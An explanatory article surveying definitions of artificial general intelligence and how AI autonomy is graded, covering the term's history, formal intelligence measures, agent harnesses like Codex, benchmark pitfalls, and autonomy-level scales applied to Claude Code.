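# Artificial general intelligence and whether AI can act independently across many purposes

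## What do "general" and "independent" mean when said of an AI system?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial intelligence system with roughly a human being's breadth of ability. Researchers have never agreed on a single definition. They disagree about how well such a system would have to perform and whether it would have to work without human direction. Google DeepMind and ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, both set out to build AGI, and the term has since steered trillions of dollars of investment, according to Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

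"General" describes the range of things a system can do. "Independent" describes how far it does them without a person directing, correcting or approving the work, which is usually called autonomy in technical writing. How well the system does each thing is a third property, though discussions of AGI often conflate it with the other two.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for governments to manage. Gubrud used the term to mean systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to copy the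 brain or be conscious. He was concerned that they would replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, and he expected this to end in a war machine that could run itself. Independence was therefore part of the idea from the start, as a consequence of replacing people.

Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines as broadly able as people, under the working title "Real AI". He emailed friends for a less provocative title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel says he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, dates the suggestion to 2001.

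The editors rejected the titles "Real AI" and "Strong AI". Goertzel told MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that "Real AI" was unfair because single-purpose programs are also real AI in their own way. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, implied that all other AI was weak, but Goertzel thought IBM's Deep Blue was rather strong at chess. The philosopher John Searle had also already used the phrase for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.

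The group wanted to distance itself from the AI research of its day, which had divided into specialised branches such as face recognition and speech recognition. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s, if you talked about building thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), the book that eventually came out of the project, distinguishes the field by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. In *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence* (O'Brien, 2024), Pei Wang, who helped to organise the first AGI conference in 2008, explains what the added G signalled: "We don't want to build tools. We want to build a thinking machine."

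The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, required "autonomous self-control" as well as the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones. Some later definitions keep the self-control requirement, while others are based on ability alone.

### Breadth, level and independence

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems on a grid that separates breadth from level of performance. Performance is measured against people who have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of fluent English writers. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" system reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system does better than everyone. Generality is the range of tasks on which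 a system reaches a chosen level.

A system's breadth therefore depends on how well it is required to perform each task. A chatbot that looks very broad when passable answers are enough looks much narrower when every answer has to satisfy an expert. Morris and colleagues also don't settle which tasks to include, or what share of them a system must pass to count as general. They expect the share to be very high but decline to name a figure, pointing out that individual people's abilities are uneven too. Goertzel had earlier conceded that no real system will ever be totally general, only more general than another.

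The grid does not include autonomy. Morris and colleagues write that AGI "is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". More capable models can work more independently, but designers and users decide how much independence to allow, and may sensibly choose less than the maximum. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a method for judging claims about AGI, also interprets the scheme as using autonomy to describe how people and the system interact, not to decide whether the system is an AGI.

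Five familiar systems show how far the properties can come apart.

| System | Breadth | Level | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Arithmetic | Far above any person | None; it computes when someone presses a key |
| Chess engine | Chess | Above every human player | Picks its own moves, in a game that someone else starts |
| Thermostat | Holding a temperature | Adequate, at a trivial task | Runs for months with nobody watching |
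| Early chatbot (ChatGPT in 2023) | Almost any topic, in text | Good at short essays and simple code, weaker at mathematics and facts | Answers a message, then waits |
| Coding agent (2026) | Whatever files and typed commands can reach | High in programming, uneven elsewhere | Takes many steps between instructions, within limits that people set |

A thermostat shows that autonomy by itself is no sign of breadth or skill. It belongs to a type that *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes as reactive, in which fixed rules link each condition to an action, with no internal picture of the world and no reasoning. Such a device can handle only the situations its designer anticipated, but it handles those without human help. It therefore has more day-to-day independence than a chess engine, despite having almost no intelligence. A fully self-driving car would also need no driver,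 but Morris and colleagues would class it as a narrow system with exceptional or superhuman performance.

Early chatbots were the reverse of the thermostat, general but not independent, and people disputed whether they counted as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that masters language can take on an unlimited set of requests. He reasons that predicting the next word of an arbitrary passage takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. On this view, breadth makes a system AGI, and better performance can come later. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is crucial but object that a model that can write code or do sums, but does not do so reliably, is not yet broad enough. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging", the lowest AI level on their scale. Both sides were assessing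 the same systems but disagreed about whether a definition of AGI should include a minimum standard of quality.

Even the calculator causes trouble at the edges. Musser calls it superhuman but narrow; the DeepMind grid files calculator software under "No AI".

In practice, the properties affect each other. Morris and colleagues suspect that a system will work well with more independence only if it can tell when to ask a person for help, an ability that thermostats and calculators lack.

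### How a model that predicts text comes to act

Most of the current argument is about large language models, which are programs trained to predict the next word in a passage. A frontier model, such as OpenAI's Astra (released in September 2026), is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. A language model alone takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program. Other software, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, does that for the model and gives it tools, memory and instructions.

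An agent here is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that it takes an action, receives the result and continues. Lassiter and Bent find no standard definition of the term. They contrast OpenAI's wording, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with that of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which describes language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's wording is about independence from the user, while Anthropic's emphasizes who controls the sequence of steps.

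Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, a long piece of text containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may touch and when it must ask permission, the name of the folder it is working in, and finally the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short structured text that names a tool and the details to pass to it. If it produces a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message without a tool call.

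In Bolin's example, a programmer asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The model's first output includes a command to read the file. The harness runs the command and appends the file's text to the prompt. Further rounds can follow in the same way, such as one in which the model issues a command to write the diagram into the file. Finally, the model reports that it has added a diagram of the client and server, and the harness returns control to the programmer. When the programmer replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, a new turn begins with the whole earlier exchange in the prompt.

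Larger jobs use the same process for longer. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a request to fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent might read several files, run the existing tests to see which fail, edit the code, run the tests again, tidy a formatting error and test once more before saving the result. One instruction from a person leads to half a dozen actions or more, and the agent uses the failed tests to make corrections that would otherwise require a person. According to Bolin, a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

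Two details of the harness matter for independence, its approval setting and how it handles memory. The harness holds the rules on permissions, so the same model can stop for a person's consent before running a command or run it without asking, depending on how someone has configured the harness. The sandbox, a restricted area that Codex sets up, covers only Codex's own command-line tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Memory matters because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can handle in one query, and the prompt grows with each action. When the prompt gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter representation, so an agent on a long job relies on a condensed record of its own earlier work.

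### What a benchmark score belongs to

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. For a chatbot, the test can be a list of questions with known answers. A test for an agent must check what the agent has done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The test should check whether the reservation is in the airline's database, regardless of what the agent says.

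SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, asks them to fix real problems that people reported in popular open-source software. An agent passes a task if its change makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. By January 2026, the best scores had risen from 40% to above 80% in a year. Terminal-Bench sets longer technical jobs, such as building the core of the Linux operating system from its source code. Such tests can be faulty. Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks whose checker looked for a file in a location the instructions never mentioned. The company adds that when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 attempts, the task is most likely broken.

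Models also give different outputs on different runs, so testers repeat each task, and the reported success rate depends on how they combine the attempts. If an agent succeeds three times in four and its attempts are statistically independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The higher figure matters to a programmer who can review several solutions and keep the good one, but the lower figure is closer to what a user will experience when nobody is checking.

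Each of these scores depends on the harness as well as the model. Anthropic writes that anyone who tests an agent is "evaluating the harness and the model working together". Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* reports a case in which a newer model appeared to have improved on an older one. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared.

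Figures on how much a harness can add are harder to find. In *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, yx-yan relays an Anthropic engineer's comparison. A single prompt to Claude produced a decent prototype in 20 minutes for $9, while the same prompt in a harness that coordinated three agents produced a working product in six hours for $200. This is one second-hand example, and the harness run cost over twenty times as much, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation rather than better design.

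Burnell and colleagues conclude that testers should evaluate the whole system, including its tools, because developers often do not disclose how their products work inside and the parts may be hard to separate anyway. They accept the awkward result that the intelligence people credit to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also make a test measure the wrong thing. If a test is meant to measure what a system remembers about history but the system can search the internet, the score reflects its searching. At a minimum, they say, any people used for comparison should get the same tools.

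## Which definitions of AGI require a system to act on its own?

A definition can make autonomy a condition of AGI either by naming it outright or by including tasks that nobody could do without acting, such as running a shop. Other definitions require only ability. A hypothetical system might take questions in words, pictures or sound, answer them all at expert level in the same forms, and then wait, without ever opening files, running programs or sending messages. Whether it would be an AGI depends almost entirely on the definition used.

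### Definitions that name autonomy

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This makes autonomy a requirement, but the charter doesn't specify how much is enough, and "most" could refer to the number of occupations, the hours people spend in them or the wages they earn. Removing "highly autonomous" would change the definition less than it seems, because most paid work involves doing things as well as knowing them. A bookkeeper has to understand the accounts, but also has to chase unpaid invoices and file returns. A system that outperformed bookkeepers would have to do those tasks too, or leave them to a person.

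OpenAI has also described AGI without mentioning autonomy or work. An older copy of its about page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". *Our principles* (2026), by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

Other writers distinguish degrees of autonomy instead of requiring a large, unspecified amount. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, reserves "full" AGI for systems capable of "autonomously performing roughly all human intellectual tasks" at or beyond expert level. "Partial" AGI does most tasks as well as an expert but has "significant but limited autonomy". *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets separate numerical minimums for autonomy and generality, so a high score on one can't make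 up for a low score on the other. Kriuk's self-published monograph, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), describes general systems as ones that form their own goals, which none of the better-known definitions requires.

### Universal intelligence and the agent it presupposes

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the most mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected dozens of definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and others, and summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would work for people, dogs and chess computers, so it could not require eyes, hands or even language.

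In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent replies with an action, chosen on the basis of everything that has happened so far. Legg and Hutter use rewards because an agent may be unable to understand instructions, and they compare the method to training an animal with treats. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

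Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

with the sum running over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale that never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits counts for about a millionth.

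The environments are weighted because there are infinitely many of them, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

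Under this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it collects a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing in the rest. A crude program that records how much reward each action has earned, and usually repeats the best one, would outrank it. Planning ahead also raises the score. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward every turn. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down afterward earns sixteen times what resting would have earned on that turn. An agent that looks only one turn ahead stays at the bottom and misses the larger reward.

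Legg and Hutter's definition requires an agent. They concede that something with no objective, or no desire to affect anything, might be intelligent in the abstract, but say its intelligence would be "unobservable and, more importantly, of no practical consequence". Their agent is independent in a limited sense. Nobody advises or corrects it between actions, but the environment sets its goal through rewards.

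No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, so nobody can compute the full score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, developed an approximation but acknowledged that building a usable test was "not straightforward". *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions but rejects using Occam's razor to justify the weights. The formula also ranks agents on a scale but does not specify the score at which one becomes an AGI.

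### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, meaning how efficiently a system learns skills rather than what it can already do. The definition takes into account the relevant knowledge the system started with (its priors), its experience of the task, and how far the test differs from the practice. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that started with less knowledge and practised less is more intelligent under this definition.

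A separate formula measures the difference between practice and test. It takes the shortest program that would have done best in practice and calculates how much more information is needed to turn it into one that passes the test, as a fraction of the passing program's length. The result lies between 0 and 1. Chollet gives an example using labelled points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have classified it correctly.

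Chollet's definition does not require independence from a user. The system receives situations, produces a program that responds to them and gets feedback, and Chollet explicitly leaves aside why it should pursue high scores. The definition does include a kind of independence from the developers. Knowledge they build in counts as priors and extra practice they supply counts as experience, so both reduce the credit the system gets for its skill.

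Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles put the idea into practice. In the original format, the solver sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and must work out the rule and produce the grid for a new case. The solver only needs to give the right answer, but the later ARC-AGI-3 is interactive, so a system has to act to do well on it.

*A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, objects that a system can become skilled at a fixed benchmark without choosing its own tasks or keeping itself in existence, as living things must. It proposes dividing the skill gained by the data, energy, development and time used, then multiplying the result by a measure of the system's viability. The resulting score would reward a strong form of independence, but it would measure how lifelike a system is. A program that solved every scientific problem while its owners paid for the electricity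 would score poorly, and it isn't clear why relying on its owners should count against its intelligence.

### Definitions based on ability

The grid from Morris and colleagues leaves autonomy out. Its rows are levels of performance, and its columns separate narrow systems, built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which cover a wide range of non-physical tasks. These include metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which is in the narrow column at the 99th-percentile level. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between the two because they measure breadth rather coarsely.

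Morris and colleagues left open which tasks to include. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to settle that by borrowing from the tests psychologists give to people. To count as an AGI under their definition, a system must equal or surpass a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They rely on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that researchers derived from a century of test results, and divide cognition into ten components worth 10% each:

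- mathematics
- reading and writing
- general knowledge
- reasoning on the spot about unfamiliar problems
- working memory, which holds information during a task
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- processing what it sees
- processing what it hears
- speed

A system that scores 100% is an AGI. The equal weights mean that brilliance in mathematics can't compensate for an inability to form memories. (GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025.)

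Autonomy isn't among the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure. They include planning under reasoning, but only as the ability to devise a sequence of actions, not to carry it out. They say that they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and that their score does not directly predict how much work a system could automate. They also exclude physical skills, which they say reflect the quality of a machine's sensors and moving parts.

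Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also derive ten faculties from human psychology, but theirs require some ability to act. They define "generation" as producing outputs that include speech, text, movements and computer control. They also include a faculty for the executive functions behind goal-directed behaviour, such as planning and holding back an impulse. They propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The ten faculties exclude a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks, because what a system tends to do is separate from what it can do.

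### The answer-only system under each definition

| Definition | Does it require autonomy? | Is the answer-only system an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, by its wording | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Indirectly; only agents can have a score | No verdict; it gets a score |
| Chollet | No | Depends on how it acquired its expertise |
| Morris and colleagues | No | Probably, if it can also learn |
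| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Almost; memory decides |
| Burnell and colleagues | Indirectly, through computer control | Not across all ten faculties |

Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't exclude a system that only answers questions, even though it is based on action, because they count so much as an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, and by that standard an answer is an action too, and an examination is an environment. Someone could even describe the history of a game to the system and ask which move should come next, since the formula doesn't distinguish between recommending a move and making it.

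Chollet's definition does not require a system to act on its own. It depends on how the system came to give expert answers. This system might learn rapidly, or it might have absorbed nearly every question in advance, and we cannot tell which from its description.

On the DeepMind grid, a system that gave expert-level answers would score at or above the 90th percentile on any task that only requires an answer, such as diagnosis, translation or legal advice. It would still have to show that it could learn new skills. Its rating could also depend on which tasks were tested. If they included booking a flight, the system could fail that task even if it could explain how to do it.

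Under *A Definition of AGI*, a system that takes no actions would lose very little of its score. It would fail one of the speed tests, which involves moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse. Memory matters more, because long-term storage makes up a tenth of the score. Part of that is remembering a person's preferences and corrections and applying them later without a reminder. A system that forgot everything after each answer would lose most or all of that tenth, however expert its answers were. Burnell and colleagues would find a larger gap in a system that cannot operate a computer, because they count that ability as part of a core faculty.

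### Should autonomy be part of the definition?

The main argument for requiring autonomy is that ability alone doesn't get work done. If a person has to carry out every answer a system gives, the system makes that person more productive but doesn't replace them, and employment forecasts depend mostly on that difference. Gubrud was worried about machines that could replace people, and a machine that only gave advice would not have worried him in the same way.

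Long tasks can also reveal weaknesses that don't show up in single questions. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time looks like an expert on a single question, but its chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that nobody fixes them. An agent that sees the results of its actions can fix some mistakes itself, as Codex does when a test fails. Doing so reliably is an ability that can't be tested with a set of separate questions.

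One argument against requiring independence is that people decide how much of it a system has, for instance through the approval setting in its harness. If a definition required a system to be working independently, a programmer could make an AGI stop being one by changing that setting, even though the model could still do everything it could before. Morris and colleagues had this in mind when they treated autonomy separately from capability. In expert surveys cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the median forecast was that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the experts gave the full automation of labour an even chance only by 2116. These forecasts predate recent progress and are probably too late, but the respondents also clearly saw a difference between what machines could do alone and what people would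 let them do.

A second argument is that a system can have major effects without acting on its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists three capabilities as especially dangerous: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Only the last is described as autonomous. A system that only answers questions, but has an expert's knowledge of virology, could help somebody make a weapon, and anyone who watched only for autonomous systems would miss it.

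Much of this disagreement goes away if "autonomous" describes what a system is able to do rather than what its users allow. A driver with a licence can drive alone even when there is an instructor in the passenger seat. On this reading, the objection about settings no longer applies to the charter's "highly autonomous", and testers can check for autonomy by giving a system a long job and leaving it alone. The answer-only system might then turn out to be an AGI. If someone put it in a loop that asked it at every step what to do next, and it finished the job, it already had the ability. If it went off course after fifty steps, its expertise on single questions had given a misleading picture. A definition can treat other qualities as abilities in the same way. Gary Marcus's 2022 wording, quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), calls for "resourcefulness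 and reliability" comparable to a human's. A system needs both when nobody is there to help, though the quoted part doesn't mention autonomy.

### Is generality always relative?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system an AGI without qualification is like calling a town "nearer" without saying nearer to what. In Majumdar's view, the claim is undefined rather than false unless it specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how they are scored, and a budget of resources such as time, memory and computation.

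The proposed alternative is a list of nine conditions defined relative to those choices. Breadth, for example, requires the system to reach a chosen score on tasks drawn at random from the distribution, with at most a chosen rate of failure. Autonomy is also required, meaning that the system must succeed at tasks generated from high-level goals without anybody reprogramming it for each one. This is a weak form of autonomy, since the goals come from outside and the answer-only system could meet the condition if those goals were all requests for information. That system would be more likely to fail the condition that access to tools must improve performance.

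Majumdar then tries to show how easily the AGI label changes with the choice of tasks. The first proof takes a system that is good at one task and bad at another. The system can qualify if the task distribution contains only the first task, and it fails if the distribution contains only the second. That is true, but no serious definition of AGI uses a single task, so the proof doesn't show that sensible choices of tasks would give different results.

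According to the fragility theorem, a system that fails at any task can lose the AGI label after an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks. The proof adds weight to a task the system fails, and it works only when the added weight is larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates. Suppose the limit is 5% and the system fails 1% of the time. It would lose the label only if a little over 4% of the weight moved to tasks it fails. A tiny change is enough only for a system already close to the limit, as with any pass mark.

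Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure, including one run by the system itself, could correctly certify every AGI and reject everything else. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which rules out such a procedure for practically every interesting property of what programs do. No general procedure can detect all faulty software either, but engineers still test it. Testing a system on a sample of tasks likewise gives evidence of whether it is an AGI, with a margin of error.

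A definition of AGI should still state the tasks and the budget, and existing definitions do this unevenly. Hendrycks and colleagues list their tasks in detail. Legg and Hutter specify a distribution over all computable environments but set no limit on the resources an agent may use. OpenAI's tasks are whatever people pay for, which changes with the economy, and Morris and colleagues leave the list open. Budgets get less attention than tasks. A system's abilities depend partly on how much its users spend, as the Anthropic engineer's comparison suggested, so a claim about those abilities is incomplete without the cost.

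### Replacing AGI with speed of adaptation

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues for dropping the term AGI. Co-author Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long maintained that human intelligence isn't general. People are good at what evolution prepared them for and can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but cheap software beats him easily.

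They judge definitions by whether the goal is achievable, whether it fits the word "general", and whether progress towards it can be measured. Legg and Hutter's definition isn't achievable, because no system with finite resources can do well in every computable environment. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Definitions based on human abilities or paid work don't fit the word "general", because they cover only part of what a mind might do. The charter's definition also fails on measurement, because testing a system against it would mean keeping up with an ever-growing list of jobs.

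Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has this if it can learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition without the human benchmark. Superhuman adaptable intelligence doesn't require autonomy, so a system that only answers questions might do very well if it mastered new subjects fast enough.

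Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the argument rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider brains general because a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and that within realistic limits people can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems.

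Each side relies on an extreme case. One assumes unlimited time and memory, which would make many simple machines general too. The other relies on the no-free-lunch theorem, but nearly all of the "possible problems" it covers have no pattern to learn, and nobody would want them solved. In ordinary use, a general practitioner or a general store covers a wide range of what people need, and AI can be called general in the same sense without contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that this dispute is just semantics. They reply that a field should choose the name of its main goal carefully, because a goal modelled on people may exclude useful things that people can't do.

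Their replacement has the difficulty Majumdar describes. Learning speed has to be measured on some set of tasks, so the result will depend on which tasks the testers choose. "Any task humans can do" is at least as long a list as the one they find unmeasurable in OpenAI's charter. For tasks beyond human ability they require "utility", but they say they haven't defined it precisely and leave that to others. A test of adaptation is harder to pass by preparing for known questions, which is a real advantage, but somebody still has to decide which new skills are worth learning.

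## How is independence graded, and who sets the goals?

An AI system's independence consists of capability (whether it can finish the work unaided), permission (whether people let it) and choice of goals (whether it decides what to work on). A system can have the first two without the third, like a taxi driver who has the skill and the licence to drive but goes where the passenger asks. Permission also doesn't always match capability, since a capable coding agent may have to ask before every command and a careless user can leave a poor one running all night. Researchers measure capability partly by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. Published scales of autonomy mostly concern permission, although some also cover capability and a few include the choice of goals.

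### Three scales

Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines. The car industry also has its own levels of driving automation.

Morris and colleagues left autonomy out of their AGI grid and graded it on a separate scale, based on the role the AI plays. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its levels on the role left to the user. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel) adapts the levels of driving automation, based on which tasks the system handles without oversight.

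| Level | By the AI's role | By the user's role | By the tasks it handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool: a person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Operator: directs everything, and the agent helps on request | One automated task, with direct oversight of the rest |
| 2 | Consultant: gives substantial help, but only when asked | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over at any time |
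| 3 | Collaborator: an equal partner in setting goals and doing tasks | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Most tasks, with a person making the critical decisions |
| 4 | Expert: leads the work, with guidance or help from a person | Approver: clears obstacles and signs off on risky actions | Every task in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
| 5 | Agent: fully autonomous | Observer: watches, and can only switch the agent off | Every task, without oversight |

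The columns' shared terms can mislead. "Consultant" means the machine in one column and the person in another, and the "agent" at the top of the first column is far more independent than today's coding agents. Morris and colleagues also give an example risk for each level. According to Lassiter and Bent, these range from over-reliance on writing tools at level 1 to mass job losses at level 4.

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with an imagined agent, whose model and tools stay the same throughout, and a user who asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on demand. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might keep the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level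 3, the agent does the research but asks which topics to explore further. The user can comment or pause it but can't take over. At level 4, the agent displays its plan without asking for comments, and stops only for something like a password or to confirm the report's format. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch.

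Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision, separate from capability, because only the rules of interaction change between levels. They also separate it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which increases with more tools. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. A higher level of autonomy does not always mean more danger. An agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval to do the same.

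Their proposed test is harder to reconcile with their definition. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, and rate it level 5 if it reached a chosen pass mark. If it fell short, a helper would offer approvals in the next round, then advice, then more direct help, until the agent passed. But an agent can fail the first round either because it lacks the skill or because its designer made it wait for approval and no one was there to give it. Both agents could get the same grade, although only the second was designed to depend on a person.

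Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid some of this confusion by treating autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is the system's power to change its surroundings. Goal complexity starts with an agent that pursues a single goal directly, then one that can take a longer sequence of actions. At level 3 the agent breaks a goal into sub-goals, and at level 4 it must balance and order many sub-goals. At level 5 it can also create its own goals without limit and interpret vague objectives. Generality runs from one specialty, such as a single game, through a family of related tasks, several domains and most domains, to everything human minds do. They prefer these five steps to the DeepMind grid's simple division between narrow and general systems.

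### Grading a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets different grades on the three scales. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. Grading involves some judgement, and these grades are reasonable for the product in 2026.

| Scale or dimension | User approves each action | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's role | 3 or 4 | 4 |
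| The user's role | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Tasks it handles | 2 | 3 |
| Efficacy | Whatever the user approves | Whatever its tools and permissions reach |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 3 | 3 |

The two scales differ most on Claude Code's default setting. Claude Code comes close to an "expert" on the scale based on the AI's role, because it leads the work by reading the files, making the plan and writing the code. It ranks near the bottom of the scale based on the user's role, because it can't do anything without consent. Even there it matches parts of two levels, since drafting the plan belongs to level 2 and waiting for approval of every action belongs to level 1.

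Changing one setting can move an agent up the user-role scale by a level or more, but doesn't change its goal complexity or generality. With automatic approval, the reasons the agent stops help indicate its level. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 35% of the stops Claude Code initiated were to offer a choice between approaches, which makes the user a consultant. Another 12% were to request passwords or access and 11% were to get approval, which makes the user an approver. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists newer Claude Code and Codex features for scheduled and background work. In the most independent of these products, a coordinating program takes jobs from a backlog and a person steps in only when something fails, which is level 4 on the user-role scale.

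Claude Code doesn't reach level 5 on any of the scales. On Feng and colleagues' scale, one reason is that users can interrupt and redirect it. Removing that control would raise its grade without making it better at programming. The unsupervised calculator program could already be at level 5 on the same scale, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would put it at level 1 because it automates a single task. Calling an agent "level 4" therefore means little without naming the scale and the agent's settings.

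### How long agents run, and how often people step in

Anthropic's study measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The duration of the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may explain part of the fall.

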